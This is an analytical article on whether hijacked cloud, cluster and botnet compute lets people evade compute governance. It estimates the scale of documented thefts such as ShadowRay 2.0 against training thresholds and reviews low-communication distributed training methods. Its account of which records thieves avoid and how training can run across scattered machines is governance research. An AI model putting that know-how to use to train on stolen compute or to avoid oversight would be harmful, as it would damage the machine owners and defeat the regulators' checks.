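# Hijacked and botnet compute as a loophole in compute governance

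## What does compute governance assume about who controls the chips?

Compute governance is AI policy that works through the hardware AI systems need. "Compute", short for computing power, is the processing that specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), do when they train or run an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A government can watch the chips to learn who is building very capable AI systems, or withhold the chips to stop certain people from building such systems.

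Compute governance works mostly through purchases and contracts, so hijacked compute is a possible loophole. Hijacked compute is processing power that someone uses without the owner's consent or obtains from a provider by fraud. For example, people break into servers, log in to other people's cloud accounts and take remote control of home computers. They can then train or run a model without buying chips or signing an honest contract.

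### Why chips are a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for compute governance at length. It divides the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute. Once data and algorithms are published, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. Chips are physical objects, and while one person is using a chip's computing power, nobody else can use it. Compute also matters because developers found that more of it reliably gave them better models. By the paper's figures, this led the training compute of notable models to double about every six months and grow by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years.

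Compute governance assumes that four properties make chips governable. Large installations are detectable because they use so much power. For example, 20,000 Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling. Chips are excludable because users must either possess them or rent them from someone who does, and the holder can always disconnect them. They are quantifiable because their number and speed can be measured. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, and a single manufacturer produces the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.

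Most of this works less well against someone who steals compute than against someone who buys chips. Power draw or satellite images can locate a data centre, but Sastry and colleagues concede that locating it does not reveal which models run inside. An intruder's job runs in a data centre whose lawful owner the authorities may already know. Concentrated supply gives governments some control over chips at the point of sale, but stolen compute comes from chips that have already been sold. Counting operations shows how much work a chip did, but not for whom.

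The argument then depends on excludability. Sastry and colleagues address theft in one sentence, writing that hackers can "theoretically" gain access to someone's compute, but that the owner can easily expel them after detecting the intrusion, for instance by monitoring energy and compute usage. The claim about expulsion is hard to dispute, but expulsion only helps after detection. The owner cannot take back the operations the intruder has already run, and may not be able to take back the product either. A trained model is a file that can be copied like any other, so an intruder who leaves with it has lost only the use of the chips.

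Because compute is rivalrous, a stolen job leaves less capacity for legitimate ones. This should help the owner notice the theft, but only when someone wants that capacity. On machines with plenty to spare, the stolen job slows nobody's work.

### Whom the rules reach

Existing and proposed compute governance relies mainly on three instruments. A compute threshold is a quantity of training FLOP above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set one at 10^26. Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to particular countries or organisations, and the United States has applied them to China since October 2022. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, an idea from banking, a cloud provider verifies who a customer is and, in some schemes, what the customer intends to do.

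Each of these measures depends on an identifiable party. A compute threshold needs a developer who adds up the FLOP and notifies an authority. An export control needs a seller, a buyer and a declared destination. A know-your-customer (KYC) check needs a customer. A duty on "the provider" of a model may well apply legally to someone using hijacked compute, but a regulator still has to know who that person is.

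The depth of this assumption is clearest in policy research on cheating. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, considers how a regulator could find a training run that a developer never declared. Its two main proposals are to have cloud companies identify customers with access to large amounts of compute, and to keep a map of large clusters and their owners, who would then be the likely candidates. This is a sensible way to list suspects if a company hides a training run on its own hardware, or on hardware it rents in its own name. But a hijacker would be on neither list, and the hijacker's victim would be on one of them and could become a suspect.

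A regulator could also estimate a model's training compute without knowing who owned the chips. Test performance rises fairly predictably with training compute, so the regulator could infer roughly how much was used from how well the model performs. The regulator would need access to the model, so this method would not help with one that its maker keeps private.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking that the figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. Ansari also argues that export controls depend on being able to verify who uses a chip, and for what, after it is sold, but do not provide a way to do so.

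Cloud companies could fill part of the gap. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they act as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers for regulators, much as airlines check passengers' identities and banks watch for laundered money. Providers already hold billing data and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware, and the paper argues that such records would link customers and their usage to real-world actors. When an account is stolen, however, the records can still show correctly which account used the hardware but no longer identify the person using it.

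### Four forms of hijacked compute

Where exactly the link breaks depends on how the thief got in, and four forms cover most of the ground.

The most direct way to hijack compute is to break into a cluster that a company, university or laboratory owns or rents, and run jobs on it. The records then list the organisation, or the employee whose login was used, as the user. If the chips needed an export licence, that licence is still accurate and names a lawful buyer.

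A thief who steals a cloud customer's password or access key (a string of characters that lets software log in to a cloud account) can rent GPUs in the customer's name without touching the customer's own machines. The provider's records show a genuine customer who passed whatever identity check applied, and that customer receives the bill. A know-your-customer (KYC) check at sign-up can't detect this theft, because the check happens before the thief gains access to the account.

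In account fraud, the thief deals directly with the provider, using the name of someone who does not exist or does not know about the account, and often does not intend to pay. This is the only form of compute theft in which the thief has to pass an identity check, so better checks could directly reduce it. A front company that lies about who controls it but pays in full also deceives the provider, though most people would sooner call that sanctions evasion than theft.

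A botnet is a network of compromised devices that someone other than their owners controls remotely. When the devices are personal computers, there is usually no record of AI use, because no cloud provider is involved and households don't report their graphics cards. The only names linked to the machine are those on the internet and electricity bills. The lack of records is partly deliberate. The US chip controls of 2022 and 2023 made exceptions for consumer-grade chips, and Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from compute governance, chiefly to protect privacy. However, they warn that consumer chips are becoming powerful enough for uses the controls were meant to prevent.

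The record can name an innocent owner, an innocent customer, a fictitious customer or nobody. An innocent owner or customer has logs, a bill and a motive to complain. A provider that rented GPUs to a fictitious customer at least knows which machines the account used and for how long. A household with a hijacked computer may notice only that the fan is loud.

### Training, fine-tuning and inference

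What a thief could do with the compute depends on which of three activities it is for, and these differ enormously in cost.

Training is the process by which a model learns from data. The model starts as a large set of numbers, its parameters, and the computer adjusts them over and over as it works through the training text, which it handles in tokens (words or pieces of words). For common language models a simple approximation gives the cost: six operations per parameter per token. Erben and colleagues explain where the six comes from. Passing a token forward through the model to get a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about twice that. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, works an example with a small language model of 3.8 billion parameters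 and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Fine-tuning is further training of a model to make it better at some task or to change how it behaves. When all the parameters are updated, each token takes as much computation as in the original training, but there are normally far fewer tokens. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens (an illustrative figure) would take about 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP, some 33,000 times less than the original training. The gap reflects current practice and could narrow. Erben and colleagues describe "large-scale post-training", in which developers use significant further compute on a finished model.

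Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs. It needs only the forward pass, so a thousand-token answer from this model takes about 7.6 × 10^12 FLOP, a ten-billionth of the compute used to train it. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues judged that most AI compute already went to inference, because popular services answer so many requests, though a single copy of a trained model might need only a few dozen chips.

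Compute thresholds count training. The European Commission's total includes fine-tuning and generating private synthetic training data, but running a finished model adds nothing to it. Erben and colleagues say that thresholds aimed at developers don't cover inference by downstream users, though they note that extra compute at this stage can improve a smaller model's performance. Someone who steals compute only to run a model that someone else trained therefore never comes near a threshold, however much they steal.

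### The H100-year

To compare a theft with a training run, both have to be in the same unit. The six-operations rule needs details of the model, which an outsider may not have. The other standard method starts from the hardware, and it works equally well for a laboratory's cluster and a stolen one:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

A chip's peak speed is the theoretical maximum stated by its maker. NVIDIA lists 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second) for the most powerful version of the H100, in the 16-bit number formats common in AI training. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which half the parameters are zero in a fixed pattern and the chip skips them. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet, the speed without sparsity is half that, or about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

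Utilisation is the share of that peak which a real workload achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for earlier steps to finish, and Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language-model training at 20% to 60%. Taking 40%, the middle of the range, is an assumption and no more than that. With it, one H100 working for a year of about 31.5 million seconds delivers

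9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP

This quantity is an H100-year. Dividing a training run's total compute by it gives the number of H100s needed to finish the run in a year. Large runs usually take two to four months, so the last column below gives the number of chips needed for a 90-day run.

| Training total | H100-years | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP (the 3.8-billion-parameter model above) | 6 | 24 |
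| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 325 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 800 | 3,250 |
| 10^26 FLOP (revoked US threshold) | 8,000 | 32,500 |

The conversion from FLOP to H100-years is rough. At 20% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP would take 1,600 H100-years, and at 60% about 530. Training in an 8-bit format doubles the chip's peak speed and could halve the number of chips needed, since the European Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision. An error of a factor of two is tolerable when the quantities being compared differ by factors of ten or a thousand. The official figures are also approximate, since the guidelines accept a developer's estimate if it is accurate to within 30%.

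A thief faces a different limit on each term in the formula. The number of chips depends on the size of the cluster or on how many GPUs a cloud account may use at once. Peak speed depends on the victim's hardware. Utilisation depends on how well the machines are connected, which is a serious constraint for a botnet. The number of seconds depends on how long the theft goes unnoticed, because the owner can expel an intruder once it is discovered. Someone who hijacked 1,000 H100s would have to hold all of them for about 290 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. If the owner noticed after 30 days, the total would be about 10^24, which is a tenth of the EU threshold but still more than ten times what the 3.8-billion-parameter model took to train.

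## How do the largest known thefts compare with a frontier training run?

The largest publicly documented hijacking of AI clusters appears to be ShadowRay 2.0, a campaign that the security company Oligo exposed in November 2025. The largest cluster known to have been hijacked in it had, on a generous estimate, the computing power of 35 to 50 H100s. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes 800 H100s running for a year, and training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) can take fifty times as much compute.

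### The ShadowRay fleet

The campaign takes its name from Ray, an open-source framework for spreading AI work over many machines. Ray's developers meant it for closely controlled private networks, so by default it accepts jobs without checking who sent them. Many users connect it to the internet anyway, which lets strangers run programs on their machines. The developers regard this as the user's configuration mistake and have never changed the default.

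Criminals have exploited the Ray flaw at least twice. The first wave of attacks came between September 2023 and March 2024, according to The Hacker News' *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Unpatched Ray Flaw to Build Self-Spreading GPU Cryptomining Botnet* (2025). Lumelsky and Elbaz's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025) attributes the second wave to new attackers, who called themselves IronErn440 and may have been active since September 2024.

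The attackers used the captured machines mainly for cryptojacking, or mining cryptocurrency on other people's hardware. They looked for Nvidia GPUs, especially A100s, the data-centre chips that preceded the H100. But one of their scripts rated any machine with eight or more processors and administrator access a "VERY GOOD BOY", a standard an office server could meet. The attackers also stole database passwords and used some of the machines to attack websites. On one victim's server, they had access to a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, AI models and datasets.

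Each captured cluster searched for further victims, so the attackers built a botnet of AI servers on several continents. More than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet at the time, but some were decoys, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. The attackers and other criminal groups competed for the same machines and shut down each other's mining programs.

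Closing the attackers' accounts barely slowed them. GitLab, a code-hosting site where they kept their software, removed them on 5 November 2025, and by 10 November they had moved to GitHub. When GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened a new account within two hours. The group held many clusters and kept finding more, so expelling it from one did little to stop it, even if expelling a detected intruder is as easy for any one owner as Sastry and colleagues say.

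Lumelsky and Elbaz give no total for the fleet, but they report that the attackers rose to first place among more than 100 participants in one mining pool, a group of miners who combine their work and share the rewards. That suggests an operation well above the hobby level, but a rank can't be converted into FLOP. The best evidence of scale is a single compromised cluster with more than a thousand active nodes, or individual machines. Lumelsky and Elbaz value clusters of this kind at $4 million a year, and elsewhere put the cloud price of this one at over $3 million. Both figures estimate what the hardware would cost to rent, not what the thieves earned from it.

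### What $4 million a year buys

The rental price gives a way to estimate the compute. A year has 8,760 hours, so

$4,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ $457 per hour

Lumelsky and Elbaz estimate that an A100 rents for $3 to $4 an hour on cloud platforms. At that price, $457 an hour rents between 115 and 150 A100s around the clock. An A100's peak speed is about 312 teraFLOPS in the 16-bit formats used for training, a little under a third of the H100's 990. In a year, 115 to 150 A100s would therefore deliver roughly 35 to 50 H100-years of compute, or between 4 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Starting from $3 million instead would give about 27 to 36 H100-years.

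The cluster's valuation is based on ordinary on-demand cloud prices, so it makes sense to divide it by the same kind of price. Some providers rent A100s for less than $3 an hour, and using their prices would give a higher chip count.

The result is an upper limit, because the calculation assumes that the whole $4 million paid for A100s, and the size of the cluster rules that out. Spread over a thousand nodes, $457 an hour is about 46 cents per node, around an eighth of the hourly price of one A100, so most of the nodes can't have contained even one. They must have been mainly ordinary servers running on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors found in every computer, which are far slower than A100s at the arithmetic that AI training needs. CPUs suited the attackers because the mining program they used runs well on them.

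The estimate also assumes that the intruders held the cluster for a full year. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe the cluster as part of the campaign's second phase, which began on 10 November 2025, eight days before they published their account. The intruders may have been inside for longer, but the published evidence doesn't establish this. Eight days at the ceiling rate comes to about one H100-year, while the European Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter example took six H100-years.

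### The distance to the frontier

Developers of frontier models seldom publish how much compute they used, so most figures for recent models are outside estimates. One such estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This equals about 40,000 H100-years, so finishing the training in 90 days would take more than 160,000 H100s.

The table below shows how long each training run would take on the ShadowRay cluster, generously assuming that all of the cluster's value was in A100s.

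| Training run | H100-years | Time on the ShadowRay cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8-billion-parameter model | 6 | 6 to 9 weeks |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 800 | 16 to 23 years |
| 10^26 FLOP (revoked US threshold) | 8,000 | 160 to 230 years |
| Grok 4 (outside estimate) | 40,000 | 800 to 1,100 years |

A thief who kept such a cluster for a couple of months could train the small model, but the other models would take far more compute. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 were double the true figure, the run would still have taken at least 400 times the compute the cluster could supply in a year. The gap may also have grown since 2025. If training compute has kept doubling about every six months, a frontier run one year after Grok 4 would need about four times as much.

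One cluster doesn't represent the whole campaign. If the attackers had held ten clusters of this size for a year, each full of A100s, they would have had 350 to 500 H100-years, which is around half the EU threshold and about 1% of the estimate for Grok 4. The machines would also have been spread across ten owners' networks, and it is much harder to train one model on ten separate clusters than on a single large one. An undetected theft could be larger than any case described here.

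### Supercomputers

Before there were many AI clusters to steal, scientific supercomputers were the obvious targets. In May 2020 intruders broke into a string of them across Europe. TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs* reported that the research centre at Jülich in Germany shut down three systems, JURECA, JUDAC and JUWELS. Dresden's technical university shut down another, and a computing centre in Bavaria disconnected a cluster from the internet. ITPro's *Supercomputers across Europe taken down by crypto-mining malware* also lists five machines at universities in south-western Germany and one in Barcelona. The University of Edinburgh took ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer, offline.

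The intruders used stolen logins. Scientists who need a lot of computing often have accounts at several centres, and many use digital keys that let them move between machines without typing a password each time. Someone who takes over one of those accounts may be able to do the same. Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, describes the attack from the University of Bath, where he led the response. A warning about ARCHER reached Bath on the night of 11 May. The next day staff found that an affected account could also log in to Bath's own machine, Balena. On 13 May they concluded that the intruders had also got into Balena, and they took it offline until 22 May. Bath counted its period under attack as 3 to 15 May.

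The intruders' motives are less clear than the headlines suggested. The security team of the European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), a federation of research computing centres, concluded that the attackers in two incidents had probably used stolen logins to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to be hard to trace. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* says that the victims were in the United States, Europe and China, and that one mining program ran for only part of each day. But in its own statement, EGI (2020) said only that mining software had affected facilities "in some instances". Edinburgh's spokesman said reports that the ARCHER incident was about mining were incorrect, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020).

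Davenport doubts the mining story more generally and thinks it may well have been cover for something else. He doesn't say what, though espionage would be a natural guess, since the machines were full of unpublished research. If he is right, some of the best-known "compute thefts" weren't primarily about compute, and the attackers may have stolen almost no processing from ARCHER.

A more recent case better shows how useful a machine of this kind would be for training a model. In May 2026 attackers twice broke into Lengau, South Africa's flagship research supercomputer, and infected it with mining software. Users noticed on 25 May that the machine was running badly. Its operators shut down the nodes and restored them, but a second attack on 30 May forced them to take the machine offline again. MyBroadband's *South Africa's flagship supercomputer hacked* (2026) lists 32,832 CPU cores, nine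 nodes with a GPU each, and a theoretical peak of 1.307 petaFLOPS (1,307 teraFLOPS), compared with a peak of 0.99 petaFLOPS for a single H100 GPU.

The two speeds aren't strictly comparable, because supercomputer rankings count operations on 64-bit numbers, which are more precise than AI training requires. CPUs like Lengau's work about twice as fast on 32-bit numbers, so the cores are equivalent to about 2.6 H100s. The nine GPUs are V100s, two generations older than the H100, and add the equivalent of about one more. A thief with undisturbed control of all of Lengau would have had fewer than four H100s' worth of training capacity. Over the six days from 25 to 30 May, that comes to less than a tenth of an H100-year.

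The same method gives a rough upper figure for 2020. According to Davenport, ARCHER and JUWELS each had about 120,000 cores. If each core ran at four times Lengau's official per-core speed, to allow for newer processors and lower precision, the two machines together would match about 40 H100s. If the intruders had taken every core for the thirteen days that Bath was under attack, they would have got about 1.4 H100-years. Any GPUs would add to this, but it is still very unlikely that the intruders controlled nearly all of both machines for that long.

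A large supercomputer can therefore be excellent for mining but poor for training a modern AI model. Using an online calculator, MyBroadband estimated that Lengau's nine GPU nodes would earn about 51 rand (roughly $3) a day, while its CPUs could earn thousands of rand a day in Monero. Yet the GPUs account for nearly a third of the machine's capacity for AI arithmetic. Criminals who choose targets by mining income will pass over some of the hardware that matters most for training, so a list of their victims isn't a good guide to what a would-be AI developer could steal.

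### A bigger theft of the wrong chips

A theft in November 2026 was far larger than ShadowRay in money terms. Luxor, which provides services to bitcoin miners, has a program called Commander that lets clients manage their machines remotely. On 14 November, attackers got into Commander and redirected the machines of more than a dozen clients. The machines kept running, but someone else collected the earnings. In Infobae's *Hackers desviaron las ganancias de mineros de bitcoin con un ataque* (2026), Luxor's chief executive puts the diverted capacity at about 13 exahashes per second, worth around $20,000 an hour. A social media user estimated that 64,000 machines were involved, which Luxor hasn't confirmed.

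At $20,000 an hour, a year of this would be worth $175 million, more than forty times the ShadowRay cluster's rental price. But it couldn't train an AI model, because Bitcoin miners use chips built to calculate one particular mathematical function, a hash, as fast as possible, and those chips can't do the multiplications that training consists of. An exahash is a billion billion hashes, so someone who mistook hashes for FLOP would conclude that attackers with 13 exahashes per second had seized the equivalent of 13,000 H100s.

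The attackers didn't keep the machines for long either. Luxor's engineers fixed the flaw within two hours and began restoring the machines to their owners' settings, according to The Block's *Luxor hit by AI-enabled attack that redirected client hashrate, says vulnerability patched* (2026).

Large bills can also be misleading. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that thieves using stolen access to hosted AI models have run up charges of as much as $1 million. But they were getting answers from a finished model and never controlled the chips it ran on.

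### How long intruders keep the machines

A thief with fewer chips could in principle compensate by running them for longer. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in thirteen days, the length of Bath's incident, would take about 22,500 H100s. Fewer than 700 would be enough over fourteen months, which is how long ShadowRay 2.0 may have been running when Oligo exposed it.

eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* describes an espionage group, which Google calls UNC6508, that kept its access to some North American research networks for more than a year. But a spy who copies a few files a week puts almost no load on the machines, whereas a training run needs as much of the hardware as it can get for weeks on end. On Lengau, users noticed something was wrong because performance was poor. The long stays on record are therefore weak evidence that someone could train a large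 model unnoticed for a year, though they show that some organisations can take a very long time to find an intruder.

Mining suits a thief who expects to lose access, because a miner earns something for each small piece of work. According to Infobae, the pool used in the Luxor theft kept paying the attackers for work they had already delivered even after Luxor had cut them off. They received about $15,700 in bitcoin. A thief who loses access during a training run can resume from a saved copy of the partly trained model, but only on another suitable cluster, and a model abandoned a tenth of the way through its planned training may not be very useful.

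### Has anyone trained a model on stolen machines?

Criminal groups and groups linked to governments have broken into companies' cloud servers and installed and run their own AI models there, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Google suspects one such group, UNC6508, of installing an open-weight model, which anyone can download, inside cloud systems it had already breached.

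ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes another case, investigated by Google's security firm Mandiant. An intruder set up a private AI system in a victim's cloud account, applied for a larger allowance of Nvidia RTX 6000 GPUs and ran several large machines at the victim's expense. The system used existing models to search and process the victim's data, which is inference rather than training.

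Thieves who break into AI infrastructure don't always use it for AI. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) reports an intrusion that the security company Darktrace described in July 2026, in which intruders mined cryptocurrency on a machine that served as a company's gateway to hosted AI models.

None of these intruders was reported to be training a model, but others may have done so undetected. Mining is relatively easy to recognise because the miner has to receive the proceeds. Bitcoin payments are public, and some mining pools publish how much each participant contributes. A training job needs no payments and no pool, so mining is probably overrepresented in published cases of compute theft. Small fine-tuning jobs would be especially easy to miss because they can finish in hours on a few GPUs.

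The evidence doesn't support a June 2026 report by the website WebProNews that Chinese hackers had used the "7777 botnet" to train AI models. Such training would be a much larger loophole in compute governance than any described so far. But the report appears to draw on an article in The Register, a technology news site, about a botnet used for scanning and a separate online influence campaign about data centres, neither of which involved training.

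A 7777 botnet does exist. MITRE's *Quad7 Activity* describes it as a network of compromised home and small-office routers, at first mostly made by TP-Link. It is named after network port 7777, which the infected devices left open. Several hacking groups linked to China have used it to guess passwords, sending their attempts through the compromised routers.

The botnet in the news that June was a different one, called JDY. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network company Lumen, counted more than 1,500 infected devices, up from about 650 in January 2024. They were routers and internet-connected equipment such as cameras, mostly in the United States. Its operators, whom Black Lotus Labs links to the Chinese state, use the devices to scan the internet for vulnerable systems, especially on US military networks. They also control some of the devices through a general remote-access tool,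 so they could run other programs, but Black Lotus Labs reports no AI training.

The influence campaign had nothing to do with the botnet. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) says the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that had written social media posts blaming AI data centres for rising electricity prices. The people behind the accounts were using a commercial chatbot to write comments and edit images. A hurried writer could easily have combined Chinese hackers, a botnet, AI and data centres into a story about training, though this is only a guess at how the mistake happened.

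Router botnets don't need fast processors to be useful to spies, because their value comes mainly from where the devices are. Traffic from an ordinary American household looks innocent, and spreading it over many addresses makes it harder to block. The US government disrupted two more Chinese espionage systems around the start of September 2026, but Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, expects Beijing to carry on because such botnets are so useful.

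The processors in JDY's devices are among the least suitable for AI that anyone could steal. The malware that Black Lotus Labs examined was built for MIPS chips, which are common in routers and other simple network equipment. Even if each device could manage 10 billion operations per second, a very generous assumption, all 1,500 together would have about 1.5% of the peak speed of one H100. At 40% utilisation, which slow home connections would rule out, they would need more than 50,000 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. The attempt would fail long before that for lack of memory, because the parameters of the 3.8-billion-parameter model take up 7.6 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, many times what a typical home router can hold.

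## Can a large model be trained on scattered machines?

The thefts on record are small, and the larger ones were spread over many owners' networks. To train a large model, a thief would probably have to train it across distant machines. People who lend or rent out their machines have already done this. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that contributors trained over ordinary internet connections, using about a twentieth of the EU's compute threshold. No one is known to have done this without the machine owners' consent, and parts of the method depend on the owners' cooperation.

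### Why training needs fast links

One chip is far too slow to train a large model, so developers divide the work among many. In the simplest arrangement, called data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text. Each group then computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter giving the direction in which that parameter should change. The groups average their gradients and make the same change to every copy, so they start the next step with identical models. The groups therefore exchange billions of numbers at every step, and a step in a data centre can take less than a second.

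Data centres have special cabling for this traffic. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Pluralis Research, puts the links between chips inside one server at hundreds of gigabytes per second and the links between servers at tens of gigabytes per second. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, more than a thousand times slower than the links between servers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that ordinary data-parallel training of a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years at that speed.

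Ordinary training also stops whenever one machine does, because no machine can begin the next step until the slowest group has finished. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A data-centre operator can replace the faulty chip and restart from a saved copy of the model. On the open internet, where machines may leave every few minutes, a run that restarted each time would make hardly any progress.

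### Training apart and averaging the results

Low-communication training reduces both problems by letting each group work alone for a while. The basic version is local SGD. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method of improving a model in small steps. In local SGD, each group takes several steps on its own copy of the model before the groups average their copies. Earlier researchers mostly had the groups synchronise at least once every 20 steps, which is still too often for slow connections.

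Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, stretched the interval to 500 steps. Every group starts from the same parameters, trains alone for H steps on its own share of the text, and sends only the net change in its parameters. It then receives the average change and starts again from the updated model. In its plainest form the update is

new parameters = old parameters + average of (each group's parameters − old parameters)

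DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the next one. If the groups' updates keep pushing a parameter in the same direction, the parameter moves faster.

A 150-million-parameter model trained across eight groups of machines that synchronised every 500 steps reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same data and compute. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 worsened perplexity by only 2.9%.

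These models were tiny, with at most 400 million parameters, and later research was less favourable. According to Epoch AI, going from one group to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 groups would need about six times the FLOP of a centralised run to match its quality.

Groups can save more traffic by compressing what they send. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues kept only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, or one in 64. Each of these took 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position, a total of 14 bits instead of the usual 32. The compression factor is therefore

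64 × 32 ÷ 14 ≈ 146

Each group stored the values it had left out and added them to later updates, so the information arrived late but wasn't lost.

The savings from H and from compression multiply. An uncompressed update for a model with 10 billion parameters is 40 gigabytes, at 4 bytes per parameter. The table shows what one group would have to upload over a 60-megabit connection. It leaves out downloads, which add to the time.

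| Method | Size of one upload | Upload time | Average traffic per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, exchange at every step | 40 GB | 89 minutes | 40 GB |
| H = 100 | 40 GB | 89 minutes | 400 MB |
| H = 100, 8 bits per value | 10 GB | 22 minutes | 100 MB |
| H = 30, compressed 146 times | 0.27 GB | 37 seconds | 9 MB |

The setup in the last row cuts traffic by a factor of about 4,400. Each exchange takes less than a minute and happens once every 30 steps, whereas in ordinary training it would stop work for an hour and a half at every step.

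DiLoCo still requires each group to hold the whole model. Pluralis avoids this by giving each machine a few of the model's layers and compressing the intermediate results about a hundredfold before passing them to the next machine. This suits machines with little memory, and the method becomes easier to use as models grow. Avraham and colleagues calculate that doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the traffic between machines but quadruples each machine's computation, leaving more time to send data while the machines compute.

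### The largest runs so far

In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, an early demonstration at a useful size, on up to 14 groups of eight H100s using the DiLoCo method with H = 100. The model performed poorly in tests by Lidin and colleagues, answering 32.7% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Meta's Llama 2 7B, a smaller model from 2023, scored 41.7%, although Meta had trained it on twice as much text.

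Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute. The table gives the main figures for these two runs and for Pluralis-8B, a more recent one. The compute totals for Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B come from the six-operations rule.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | H100-years | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 5 | up to 14 groups at once |
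| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 38 | about 17 at once, at least 70 in all |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 2 | 330 contributor machines |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It did somewhat worse than Llama 2 70B on several other tests. After further training as a chatbot, it solved 63.9% of school mathematics problems in one test, against 79.0% for K2-Chat, a model of similar size trained on a conventional cluster. The internet run therefore produced a model that was competent by the standards of 2023, when Llama 2 came out, but far from the frontier of 2026.

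Covenant-72B lost little time to slow connections. Its participants alternated between computing for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for about 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5% of the time computing, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1.

The Covenant run was less scattered than it might sound, though, because each participant had to supply at least eight Nvidia B200s, the generation after the H100. In effect, the run linked about 17 data-centre servers. Each round covered roughly 200 million tokens and lasted just over 21 minutes, which implies about 80 days for the whole run. Someone repeating it on hijacked machines would have to keep control of around 17 such servers, or replace any they lost, for nearly three months. The total compute, 38 H100-years, is about what the ShadowRay 2.0 cluster could have supplied in a year on the most generous assumptions.

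Pluralis-8B came closer to the popular idea of scattered training, since most of its contributors used consumer graphics cards. Training ran for 40 days with machines constantly joining and leaving, and Avraham and colleagues report that the result was nearly as good as a centralised reference run's. But the run used only about a twentieth of Covenant-72B's compute.

0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, has a rival claim to the record. It says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model over 1-gigabit internet connections in July 2025, using technology it developed with China Mobile. We can't tell from the parameter count whether this run used more compute than Covenant-72B, because the count doesn't show how much training the model received. In March 2026 the company announced that it was retraining the model in public and would release the results, which should make the claim easier to judge.

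Parameter count is also a poor guide to a model's quality. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained over the internet by the Psyche network, scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing, in tests by Lidin and colleagues, who made a competing model. They tested a checkpoint from an unfinished project, but it had already been trained on more text than INTELLECT-1 had.

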